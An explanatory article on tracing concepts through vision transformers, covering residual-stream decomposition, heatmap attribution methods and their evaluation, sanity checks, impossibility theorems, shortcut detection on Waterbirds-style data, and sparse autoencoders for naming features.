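# Tracing concepts through vision transformers, and how faithfully the traces explain predictions

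## What a vision transformer computes and what a circuit is

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that turns an image into a prediction, most often a class such as "freight car" or "waterbird". It cuts the image into small squares, represents each square as a list of numbers, updates those lists through a dozen or more layers, and uses one of the final lists to score every class. Training sets the numbers that govern these updates, and nobody assigns them meanings. Circuit tracing is a group of methods for recovering some of what they mean. These methods describe the computation behind a prediction as a graph whose nodes are internal concepts or components and whose edges are their influences on one another. Researchers first developed the idea on convolutional networks and language models, and have applied it to vision transformers mostly since 2025.

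People who audit classifiers can use such a graph to look for cases where a model reaches the right answer through a cue unrelated to the class. Average accuracy may not reveal this until someone tests the model on images without the cue.

### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer in the form that most later work uses. Its base-sized model with patches 16 pixels wide, ViT-B/16, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the model must classify a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a gull over the sea as "waterbird" or "landbird".

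The model first cuts the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 square patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 768 numbers, and a learned matrix maps them to a vector that also has 768 entries, the length the model uses from then on. The model also includes one more learned vector, called the CLS token (for "class"), which does not correspond to any patch. It then adds a position embedding, a learned code for the patch's place in the grid, to each of the 197 vectors. Before training, these codes contain no information about two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data that one patch lies above another. From here on, "token" means one of these 197 vectors as it passes through the layers.

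Twelve layers follow, each with an attention block and then an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a basic kind of neural network). The two blocks have different functions.

Attention moves information between tokens. Every attention block in ViT-B/16 has 12 heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all 197 tokens that sum to one, then adds a mix of information from those tokens, weighted accordingly. A head might put most of the CLS token's weight on the patches that show the gull's beak, and so copy something about the beak into the CLS token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of small language models, that a head's work has two separate parts. One pair of learned matrices determines which tokens the information comes from, and another determines what information the head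 takes from them and how it adds the result to the receiving token.

An MLP block applies the same small network to each token separately, so it moves no information between tokens. The network expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a non-linear function, and reduces the result back to 768 numbers. If a prediction depends on a beak in one patch and a wing in another, attention has to bring information about both into one token before an MLP block can use them together.

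After the twelfth layer, the model keeps only the CLS token. It normalises that token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class. This gives the logits, the raw scores for "waterbird" and "landbird", which a final function turns into probabilities.

### The residual stream as a sum

Tracing is possible only because each block adds its output to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every block reads from and adds to.

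The final CLS token is therefore a sum that one can write out term by term, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did:

$$z^{\text{final}}_{\text{CLS}} \;=\; z^{0}_{\text{CLS}} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=0}^{196} a^{\,l,h}_{i} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{12} m^{\,l}$$

Here $z^{0}_{\text{CLS}}$ is the CLS token's starting vector, $a^{\,l,h}_{i}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ added to it from token $i$, and $m^{\,l}$ is what the MLP block of layer $l$ added. ViT-B/16 has 28,368 attention terms, 12 MLP terms and the starting vector.

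The logit for class $k$ is the product of this vector with a fixed row of weights $w_k$. Because the vector is a sum, each term contributes its own share of the logit, for example from one head's attention to one patch or from one MLP block. The normalisation step rescales the vector by an amount that depends on all the terms together, so the shares add up exactly only if one holds that amount fixed. Gandelsman and colleagues leave this step out of their main derivation and treat it in an appendix. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, add that the sum is this simple only for plain ViTs. Variants that restrict attention to windows or grids of patches need a more careful derivation.

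The larger difficulty is that the sum includes only what each component adds directly to the final vector. Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much each kind of term matters by replacing it with its average over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing all the MLP terms of a B/16 model at once reduced accuracy only from 70.22% to 67.04%. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also made little difference. But the test removed only the direct contributions of the MLP blocks and early layers and kept their effects on later heads, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant. An early block that detects feathers may contribute almost nothing to the logit directly and still be indispensable, because a head in layer 10 depends on its output. Finding such a block requires a graph that traces influence from one component to another.

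### Supervised ViTs, CLIP and DINO

Tracing studies work on three kinds of model. Their layers are much the same, but the models are trained differently, so what counts as a class score also differs.

A supervised ViT learns from images with class labels. Its logits come from the final matrix described above, so $w_k$ is part of the model and "the logit for waterbird" has a clear meaning.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training raises the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own text, and lowers its similarity to the other texts in the batch. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To classify a picture, the user writes each class name into a template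 such as "An image of a waterbird", the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the class whose vector is most similar to the image's is the prediction. The text vector takes the place of $w_k$, so a CLIP model with a ViT as its image encoder can be split into the same kind of sum. The prediction also depends on how the classes are worded, which the user can change without changing the model.

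DINO learns from images alone, without labels or captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) scaled a related method to 142 million curated images and added a second task, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches missing from the student's input.

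Models of this kind don't produce class scores, so researchers have to add a classifier. Caron and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen ViT-B/16 and reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet; a vote among the most similar stored images reached 76.1%. A trace of a DINO "prediction" therefore explains the network and the added classifier together. If the prediction relies on water, that reliance could come from the classifier's weights, from a network that never separated birds from their surroundings, or from both.

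### Nodes, edges and circuits

This sense of "circuit" comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which used the word for a subgraph of a neural network. A node is a part of the network that can be more or less active, and an edge is the influence of one node on a later one. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that, according to whoever extracted it, produces a given output. A trace is a circuit that explains one prediction or one class.

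The researcher chooses what to use as nodes, and the rest of the analysis depends on that choice. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) uses attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge from one node to another is the part of the second node's input that the first node added to the residual stream. That input contains the output of every earlier block, so edges can skip any number of layers, and a full graph has a great many of them. The paper writes the model as a graph $G = (V, E)$ and defines a circuit as a subset of the edges, $E_C \subseteq E$. These nodes certainly exist in the model, but a label like "head 5 in layer 9" gives only a location. An auditor who wants to trace the concept of water still has to find out what the head does.

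*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead uses features as nodes, with edges between adjacent layers. Features are learned directions in the residual stream that people can give names such as "green" or "round shape". These nodes are easier to interpret, but the researchers had to train separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to find them.

Single neurons are already present in the model and much smaller than heads, but they make poor nodes for a circuit graph because one neuron often becomes active for several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was not responding to some subtle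 likeness between cats and cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make the graph hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single edge between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we can't tell from its strength which of them mattered on a given image.

In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it happens because it saves neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles, and the overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

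The case against single units is, if anything, stronger in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's output unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any one of the stream's 768 coordinates to stand for a concept. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also describes ViTs as more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

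### From InceptionV1 to vision transformers

Olah and colleagues read their circuits from the weights by hand. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small fixed grid of numbers, and in the grids that feed a curve detector, the large positive weights lie along a curve. They also found two mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which suppress each other before feeding a neuron that responds to either. Reading circuits by hand does not carry over easily to transformers, because the attention weights between tokens change with every image. For language models, researchers turned to automated methods. According to Żukowska and colleagues, a central method, by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, tests edges one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the output; faster approximations followed, while work on vision largely stayed with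 neurons, channels and features. In February 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) still listed the extraction of task-specific circuits as an open problem for models that combine images and text, including CLIP. The feature circuits of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* came later that year, and the head-and-block circuits of Żukowska and colleagues followed in 2026.

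### Bird or water?

Back to the gull. The model's output is "waterbird", which is correct. Was it because of the bird or because of the water?

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied this question with a dataset called Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A convolutional network with standard training classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

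A gap like that is good evidence that the model relies on the background across many images, but it doesn't show whether the background decided the prediction for the single gull, or where in the network the background comes in. A trace should show both. The model was right for a good reason if the strongest path to the "waterbird" logit runs through nodes for a hooked beak and webbed feet. If that path runs through nodes for blue and for waves instead, the model would probably fail on a gull in a car park. In practice both kinds of path probably contribute, so the trace needs reliable numbers on its edges as well as names for its nodes. Knowing which tokens the evidence came from in the last layers isn't enough either, because attention has by then moved information between tokens many times, and a vector that began as a patch of wing may contain a lot of information about the sea.

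## Heatmaps of image regions and what they leave out

To check whether the model used the bird or the water, an auditor would probably start with a heatmap, which scores each of the 196 patches by its importance to the prediction. If the high-scoring patches lie on the water, the model may be wrongly relying on it. Heatmaps take little compute and are easy to read, but how much an auditor can conclude from one depends on how its scores are computed, which varies considerably between methods.

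### How the methods assign scores

A model gives image $x$ a score $f_y(x)$ for class $y$. The input gradient, $\partial f_y/\partial x_j$, is the rate at which that score changes when the pixel value $x_j$ changes slightly. One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel, and adding up the absolute values within each patch gives a heatmap. Some variants multiply the gradient by the pixel value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added.

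Gradients fail to show which patches a score depends on when the score has levelled off. For example, a toy model could compute its "waterbird" score as $\min(20, \sum_j x_j)$, where $x_j$ is 1 for a patch of water at full brightness and 0 for a black one. The score depends only on water, but in a photograph with 100 bright patches of water the gradient is zero everywhere, because a slight change to any patch leaves the total far above 20.

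Integrated gradients get round this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar x$, often a black one, to the photograph:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy model, the total reaches 20 a fifth of the way along the path. The gradient is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each patch of water gets a score of 0.2, and the hundred scores add up to 20. Integrated gradients always add up to $f_y(x)-f_y(\bar x)$, a property called completeness.

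Noisy gradients are an added difficulty with transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* handles this with LibraGrad, a correction that prunes and rescales some of the paths along which the gradient flows backwards.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for language models in 2020, uses the attention weights instead of the gradient. For each layer $l$ it averages the weights over all heads into one 197-by-197 matrix $\bar A^{l}$, then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each token forward unchanged:

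$$\tilde A^{l}=\tfrac12\left(\bar A^{l}+I\right),\qquad R=\tilde A^{12}\tilde A^{11}\cdots\tilde A^{1}$$

The heatmap is the CLS token's row of $R$. No class appears in these formulas, so rollout gives the same heatmap for "waterbird" as for "landbird". It also leaves out the MLP blocks and the content that the heads copy, even though a head can put most of its weight on a patch and copy almost nothing from it. Xie, Li and colleagues, in *ViT-CX*, say that heatmaps based on the CLS token's attention are often unsatisfactory, and build theirs from the effect of patch embeddings on the output.

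Relevance propagation starts from the logit and divides it among the units that produced it, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, where unit $i$ sends $x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, a common rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\epsilon+\sum_{k} x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

A unit that supplied 30% of the input to $j$ thus receives about 30% of $j$'s relevance. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Attention layers need extra rules because they multiply activations together. Transformer Attribution (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score, which makes the result specific to a class. It then keeps the positive part, averages over heads and combines the layers much as rollout does.

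Occlusion is the most direct of these methods because it experiments on the model itself. It covers patch $i$ with grey or black, runs the model again and records the drop in score, $A_i = f_y(x)-f_y(x_{\setminus i})$. It handles redundant evidence badly. In the toy model, covering one patch of water leaves 99 others, so the score stays at 20. RISE covers random sets of patches and gives each patch the average score of the images in which it stayed visible. This helps only if the masks hide enough of the water, because the toy model's score would still be 20 with half the sea visible.

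### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody has the correct heatmap of a real model to compare these with, so researchers score heatmaps by experiment. The deletion test ranks the patches from most to least important and replaces them in that order with a constant colour, recording the class score after each step. If $x^{(-k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ patches, the result is roughly the average

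$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_y\!\left(x^{(-k)}\right)$$

and a low value is good, since removing the patches that matter should make the score fall early. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and sharpens the top patches first, so there a high value is good.

The standard objection is that half-deleted photographs resemble nothing in the training data. A grey square on the sea could activate whatever the model uses to recognise rocks. The "waterbird" score would then fall for a reason unrelated to the hidden patch's contribution. Retraining the model with half-deleted images would add them to the training data, but the test would then evaluate a different model.

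A gentler replacement helps somewhat. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each patch with its mean colour. On the one photograph it uses, of a dog and a cat, the logits for the two classes differ by no more than 0.01 when the image is fully pixelated. In the gull image, though, mean colours would leave the sea blue, so this test would not remove the shortcut if the model was relying on blue.

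A method can also score well because it was trained on the metric used to evaluate it. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* learns its scores by optimising the same curve the paper uses to evaluate them, so the paper treats the good result only as a check that the algorithm works on a vision transformer.

### Patching activations instead of pixels

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CAAP. It uses activation patching, which replaces a model's internal activations on one image with those from another.

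CAAP first runs the model on the photograph and on a plain white image, and stores every token at every layer. To score patch $p_i$, it takes the run on the white image and overwrites the tokens in a 3-by-3 block around $p_i$ with the ones from the photograph, from the first layer up to two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 of 24 in a large ViT). It then recomputes the CLS token, which now collects information from nine tokens of the photograph and a great many blank ones. Beyond the cutoff it recomputes the nine tokens as well. The heatmap value is the class score that comes out:

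$$A(p_i)=f_y\big(c^{*}(p_i)\big)$$

where $c^{*}(p_i)$ stands for the patched run. Nothing here requires a separate run for each patch. The implementation puts many CLS tokens into one pass, one per patch, and prevents them from exchanging information.

The cutoff is based on measurements of attention across layers. In the early layers, tokens on an object increasingly attend to other tokens on the same object. This preference peaks around the middle of the network, after which attention from the object to the background grows. Patching all the way to the top would therefore mix information from the rest of the scene into every patch's score. Using a block of nine tokens also matters, since single tokens gave the worst results of the four shapes that Izadi and colleagues tried.

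They compared CAAP with ten other methods on a fixed random sample of 500 images per dataset. These are some of their results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, in per cent. The last column gives the pointing game score, the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the object's annotated outline.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game |
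|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 54.68 | 49.83 | −4.85 | 14.84 |
| Gradient times input, over several layers | 50.41 | 55.90 | 5.49 | 42.19 |
| The same with LibraGrad | 37.53 | 65.41 | 27.88 | 46.88 |
| Transformer Attribution | 39.49 | 60.73 | 21.24 | 35.16 |
| RISE | 42.65 | 66.85 | 24.20 | 53.91 |
| ViT-CX | 33.94 | 62.41 | 28.47 | 67.19 |
| MDA | 46.63 | 56.16 | 9.53 | 17.19 |
| CAAP | 32.62 | 64.77 | 32.15 | 65.63 |

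CAAP has the best difference between the insertion and deletion scores, though RISE and the corrected gradient score better on insertion. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, RISE also has a better difference than CAAP, 23.13 against 20.33. Correcting the gradient raises its score from 5.49 to 27.88, which suggests that much of the error in gradient heatmaps on transformers is noise that can be removed. MDA scores surprisingly low for a method that optimises its heatmaps directly for deletion and insertion. This may mean that the tests depend heavily on details such as the replacement colour or the order of steps.

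How much does patching activations add to simply pasting pixels? Izadi and colleagues also tried inserting the same 3-by-3 block of the photograph into a blank image. On a large supervised ViT, CAAP was clearly better, with 42.67 against 55.63 on deletion and 73.42 against 69.51 on insertion. On DeiT3, another supervised model, the two were close: 31.56 against 33.33, and 64.84 against 64.50. (The paper lists a much larger gap between the two methods in its combined score, but its figures for pasted pixels there do not equal insertion minus deletion.)

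The same experiments show why deletion scores are hard to compare across models. CAAP's deletion score was 13.53 on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 42.67 on the large ViT. Izadi and colleagues think transformers cope better with unnatural images, so a convolutional network's score may drop sooner whichever patches are removed first. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the heatmaps were three times better on ResNet-18.

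For an audit, CAAP has a more serious limit. By layer 16, attention may already have mixed information about the sea into the wing's tokens, so a bright wing shows that those tokens contain enough to support "waterbird", but not that the information came from the wing's pixels. The pointing game counts a heatmap as right whenever its brightest spot lies on the object. If the model relied on the water, the pointing game would therefore count this misleading heatmap as right and a faithful one as wrong.

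Scores for individual image patches also leave out how the patches interact. If a beak strongly affects the prediction only when a wing is present, no single score for the beak is quite right. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) rederived what activation patching estimates and found that the effect it assigns to one component also contains interaction effects.

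### Networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by checking whether heatmaps changed when they randomised the model's weights or its training labels. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output. In the label experiment, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and it did no better than chance on new images.

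Heatmaps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, changed a lot when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back, produced nearly the same heatmap however much of the network was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

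Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The ranking of patches by absolute value also stayed similar, but the signed ranking lost its correlation with the original almost at once. The bird probably stays visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the photograph shows up in the heatmap whatever the gradient is. An auditor who judges such a heatmap by eye, without the signs, could easily mistake one from a broken network for a real explanation.

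*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same for relevance propagation on VGG-16, a convolutional network: the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks were randomised. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of such tests depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. On a photograph with a single bird in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird, so similar heatmaps are weaker evidence against a method than they seem.

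There is less evidence on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on HiT, a vision transformer designed for patch-level explanations, and its heatmaps changed strongly as the weights became random. That result covers only HiT's own heatmaps. The first step of the check, randomising the matrix that turns the CLS token into class scores, cannot change an attention rollout heatmap because rollout never uses that matrix.

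### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better engineering might fix a method that fails these checks, but it can't fix some other failures. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, any method that is both complete, in the sense above, and linear will in some cases do no better than random guessing about how the model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear.

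A case with one input shows why. Let $x$ be the blueness of the sea, 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph, and let $f(x)$ be a model's score. As $x$ increases, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1)-f(0)=1$ for both models. But making the sea in the photograph slightly less blue lowers A's score and raises B's. An auditor can't tell from the attribution which will happen, because it depends only on the scores at the two endpoints.

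The theorem shows that integrated gradients can mislead, but not that they do so on every photograph. It does not cover plain gradients, rollout or CAAP, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For the gull, that would mean rendering the sea in ten shades and recording the score for each.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (able to order every pair of features). The proof assumes that some equally good models rely more on one feature and some on the other, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change between models. One would expect this in a dataset like Waterbirds, where birds and backgrounds are closely matched. The theorem doesn't prevent auditing one fixed model, but it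 means that a clean result may not carry over when the developer retrains the model on the same data.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case than those above, in which the auditor doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

They planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling dog breeds apart. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. To test whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every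 shortcut. Because they knew where the shortcut was, they knew what a correct heatmap would look like and could score how similar each heatmap was to it, with 0.2 to 0.4 counting as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

On X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps of spurious bone-age models resembled the correct answer fairly well, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method. But the heatmaps of normal models, which ignored the tag, falsely highlighted it too, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. On dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

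An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may have only images without one. On those images, the heatmaps of spurious and normal bone-age models differed for most methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But the auditor has one model and no normal version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded more favourably that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also evaluates them by comparing spurious with non-spurious models, so the same reservation applies.

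The 2022 study also tested the methods on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a spurious model, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the participants knew about possible shortcuts. Heatmaps seem to have made people warier without leading them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts instead of a heatmap. The models in this study were all convolutional networks, so how well the results apply to transformers is an open question.

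Some developers may also have reasons to hide a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks from the 2010s that manipulate heatmaps. In one of them, Ghorbani and colleagues changed images almost invisibly, which shifted the heatmap but left the prediction the same. In 2019 Heo and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model until its heatmaps highlighted harmless regions, while its accuracy barely changed. This is possible because a gradient describes how the score would change in directions in which real photographs hardly ever vary, and a developer can change the model's behavior in those directions with little effect on its accuracy. An auditor who receives heatmaps but has no access to the model should give them little weight.

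### One bright apple, three models

Even a perfect heatmap can leave out which feature a classifier relied on. For example, three classifiers could all predict "apple" for a photograph of a red apple with a small sticker on it. One could rely on the colour red, another on the round outline, and the third on the sticker, because apples were the only fruit with stickers in its training photographs. All three heatmaps would correctly highlight a region on the apple.

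A sharper heatmap might single out the sticker if the sticker fills at least one patch. CAAP's blocks are 48 pixels wide in a model with 16-pixel patches, and every block that includes the sticker would get a high score. On an apple about 50 pixels across, the heatmap would look much like that of a model that uses the whole fruit. Colour and shape are even harder to separate. An outline is visible only as a change of colour, so they occupy many of the same pixels, and covering those pixels removes both.

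The three models would make different errors on other images. The colour model would probably fail on a green apple and the outline model on a slice, while the sticker model would label a pear as an apple if it had a sticker. The original heatmap doesn't predict these errors, because it assigns numbers to places and the models differ in what they use at the same place.

Bright patches on the background are ambiguous too. One model might use the white table to estimate the colour of the light and correct the apple's colour. Another might have learned that apples lie on tables. Covering the table changes the score in both cases, but only the second model uses a shortcut. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trace concepts for this reason in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They argue that heatmaps show only where a model focuses, while a graph of concepts is meant to show how the model processes what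 is there.

### What heatmaps are good for

Heatmaps work best for confirming a suspicion about something visible in a distinct part of the image, such as a hospital tag in a corner. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the auditor needs images that contain the suspected signal and must compute the heatmap for the class associated with it. This excludes rollout, which doesn't produce class-specific heatmaps. Given the false alarms, it would be sensible to run the same images through a model known to ignore the signal, if one exists, and then to remove the tag and see whether the audited model's prediction changes.

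Heatmaps also help auditors decide where to experiment, and they take little compute. CAAP needs one run for the photograph and one for all the patches, so an auditor can go through thousands of images and pick out those where high scores fall far from the object. If the heatmap highlights the sea behind a gull, the next step is to cut the bird out and paste it onto a car park. The same test is still worthwhile if only the bird is highlighted, since its tokens may have taken in information about the sea as they passed through the model.

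## Turning activations into named concepts

To tell the three apple classifiers apart, an auditor needs a graph whose nodes stand for things like "red", "round" and "sticker". Since single neurons and coordinates make poor nodes, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each token's vector as a sum of a few features. A person or another model then names a feature by looking at the images that activate it, and the named feature is called a concept.

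Naming an SAE's features relies much more on judgement than training the SAE does, because training has a numerical target that anyone can check. An auditor who reads "graffiti" or "water" on a graph has to trust that the name fits.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a common variant, the TopK SAE, on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, with a separate SAE for each layer. If $x$ is one token's vector, the SAE computes

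$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The SAE subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation vector and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives one score per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The SAE multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, adds up the results and adds the offset back. The sum, $\hat x$, approximates the original vector.

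Suppose vectors have three entries instead of 768, the offset is zero, and the dictionary (the full set of features) has four entries. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The token $x=(4,1,3)$ comes from a patch where the gull's wing meets the sea.

| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| white feathers | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| ripples | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| blue | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
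| sand | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.8 |

With $k=2$, the SAE keeps "white feathers" and "blue" and reconstructs the token as $4\cdot(1,0,0)+3\cdot(0,0,1)=(4,0,3)$. The error is $\epsilon=x-\hat x=(0,1,0)$. Its squared length is 1 and the token's is 26, so the SAE leaves 3.8% of the token's squared length unexplained.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to minimize $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ over all the tokens of the ImageNet training images. Superposition is the reason to expect readable features, since this target doesn't refer to meaning. If the model stores many concepts in overlapping directions and only a few of them occur in any one patch, then the directions that can rebuild every patch from a few parts should tend to be those concepts. A second, lightly weighted term trains features that have stopped being active on any image to reconstruct the remaining error, so that they don't go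 unused.

### The error term

In the toy example, the error consists entirely of the "ripples" feature, which was present but too weak to make the top two. A later layer could still use this feature, in which case an auditor who saw only the named features would miss evidence about water. In a real SAE, the error also contains whatever the dictionary has no direction for, and this part has no name. The residual replacement study keeps the error in the graph as a separate node, and in one published circuit the layer 2 error is one of the inputs to a feature that detects the left side of an object.

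The study accepted an SAE if it left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. The measure uses squared lengths, so this threshold is looser than it sounds. At 15%, the error vector is still 39% as long as the original vector. Deeper layers generally needed a larger $k$ or more features to reach the threshold, although the last two layers needed fewer.

The size of the error also doesn't show how much it affects the prediction, so researchers replace $x$ with $\hat x$ in the model and run the remaining layers. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs for vision models, reports that this sometimes lowers the model's loss, which means its predictions improve. That complicates an audit, because a model that predicts better with $\hat x$ isn't computing quite the same thing as the original. *Prisma* also found that good SAEs for vision can need many more active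 features per token than those for language, which makes the graphs larger.

A bigger dictionary or a larger $k$ reduces the error but may make the features harder to read. Chen and colleagues varied both settings for a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of sparse network, trained on CLIP. As reconstruction improved, the features became less focused on a single concept, and the team settled on a dictionary of 6,144 features with a sparsity setting of 35. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports that wide dictionaries, along with sparsity, did most to make units respond to one thing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to human-annotated concepts in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and found that larger dictionaries can fit those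 concepts less well.

The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. A large dictionary could split "water" into "ripples near the horizon", "dark water" and "foam". Each feature covers one thing, so it would score well on a measure of focus, but none matches the auditor's broader concept of water.

### Naming features by hand

The residual replacement study contains the largest set of manual labels for vision transformers so far. It covers 200 features per layer in the three models, about 6,600 in total, which is a small sample of each dictionary. One published circuit in the supervised ViT includes feature number 3,063 of layer 8, so that layer has at least 3,063 features and the labels cover less than 7% of them.

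For each feature, annotators saw the images and individual patches that activated it most strongly, the class labels of those images, and the classes whose scores the feature's direction would raise if multiplied directly by the model's final matrix. The patches were essential in the early layers, where a feature may be active on only one of 196 patches. An annotator who saw only a photograph of a whole street could not tell that the feature responds to one corner of a window frame. Chen and colleagues similarly overlay a feature's activation at each patch on the image. This map helps show whether a feature that is active on gull photographs responds to the gull or the sea. In late layers, the mixing of information between tokens limits these maps, just as it limits heatmaps.

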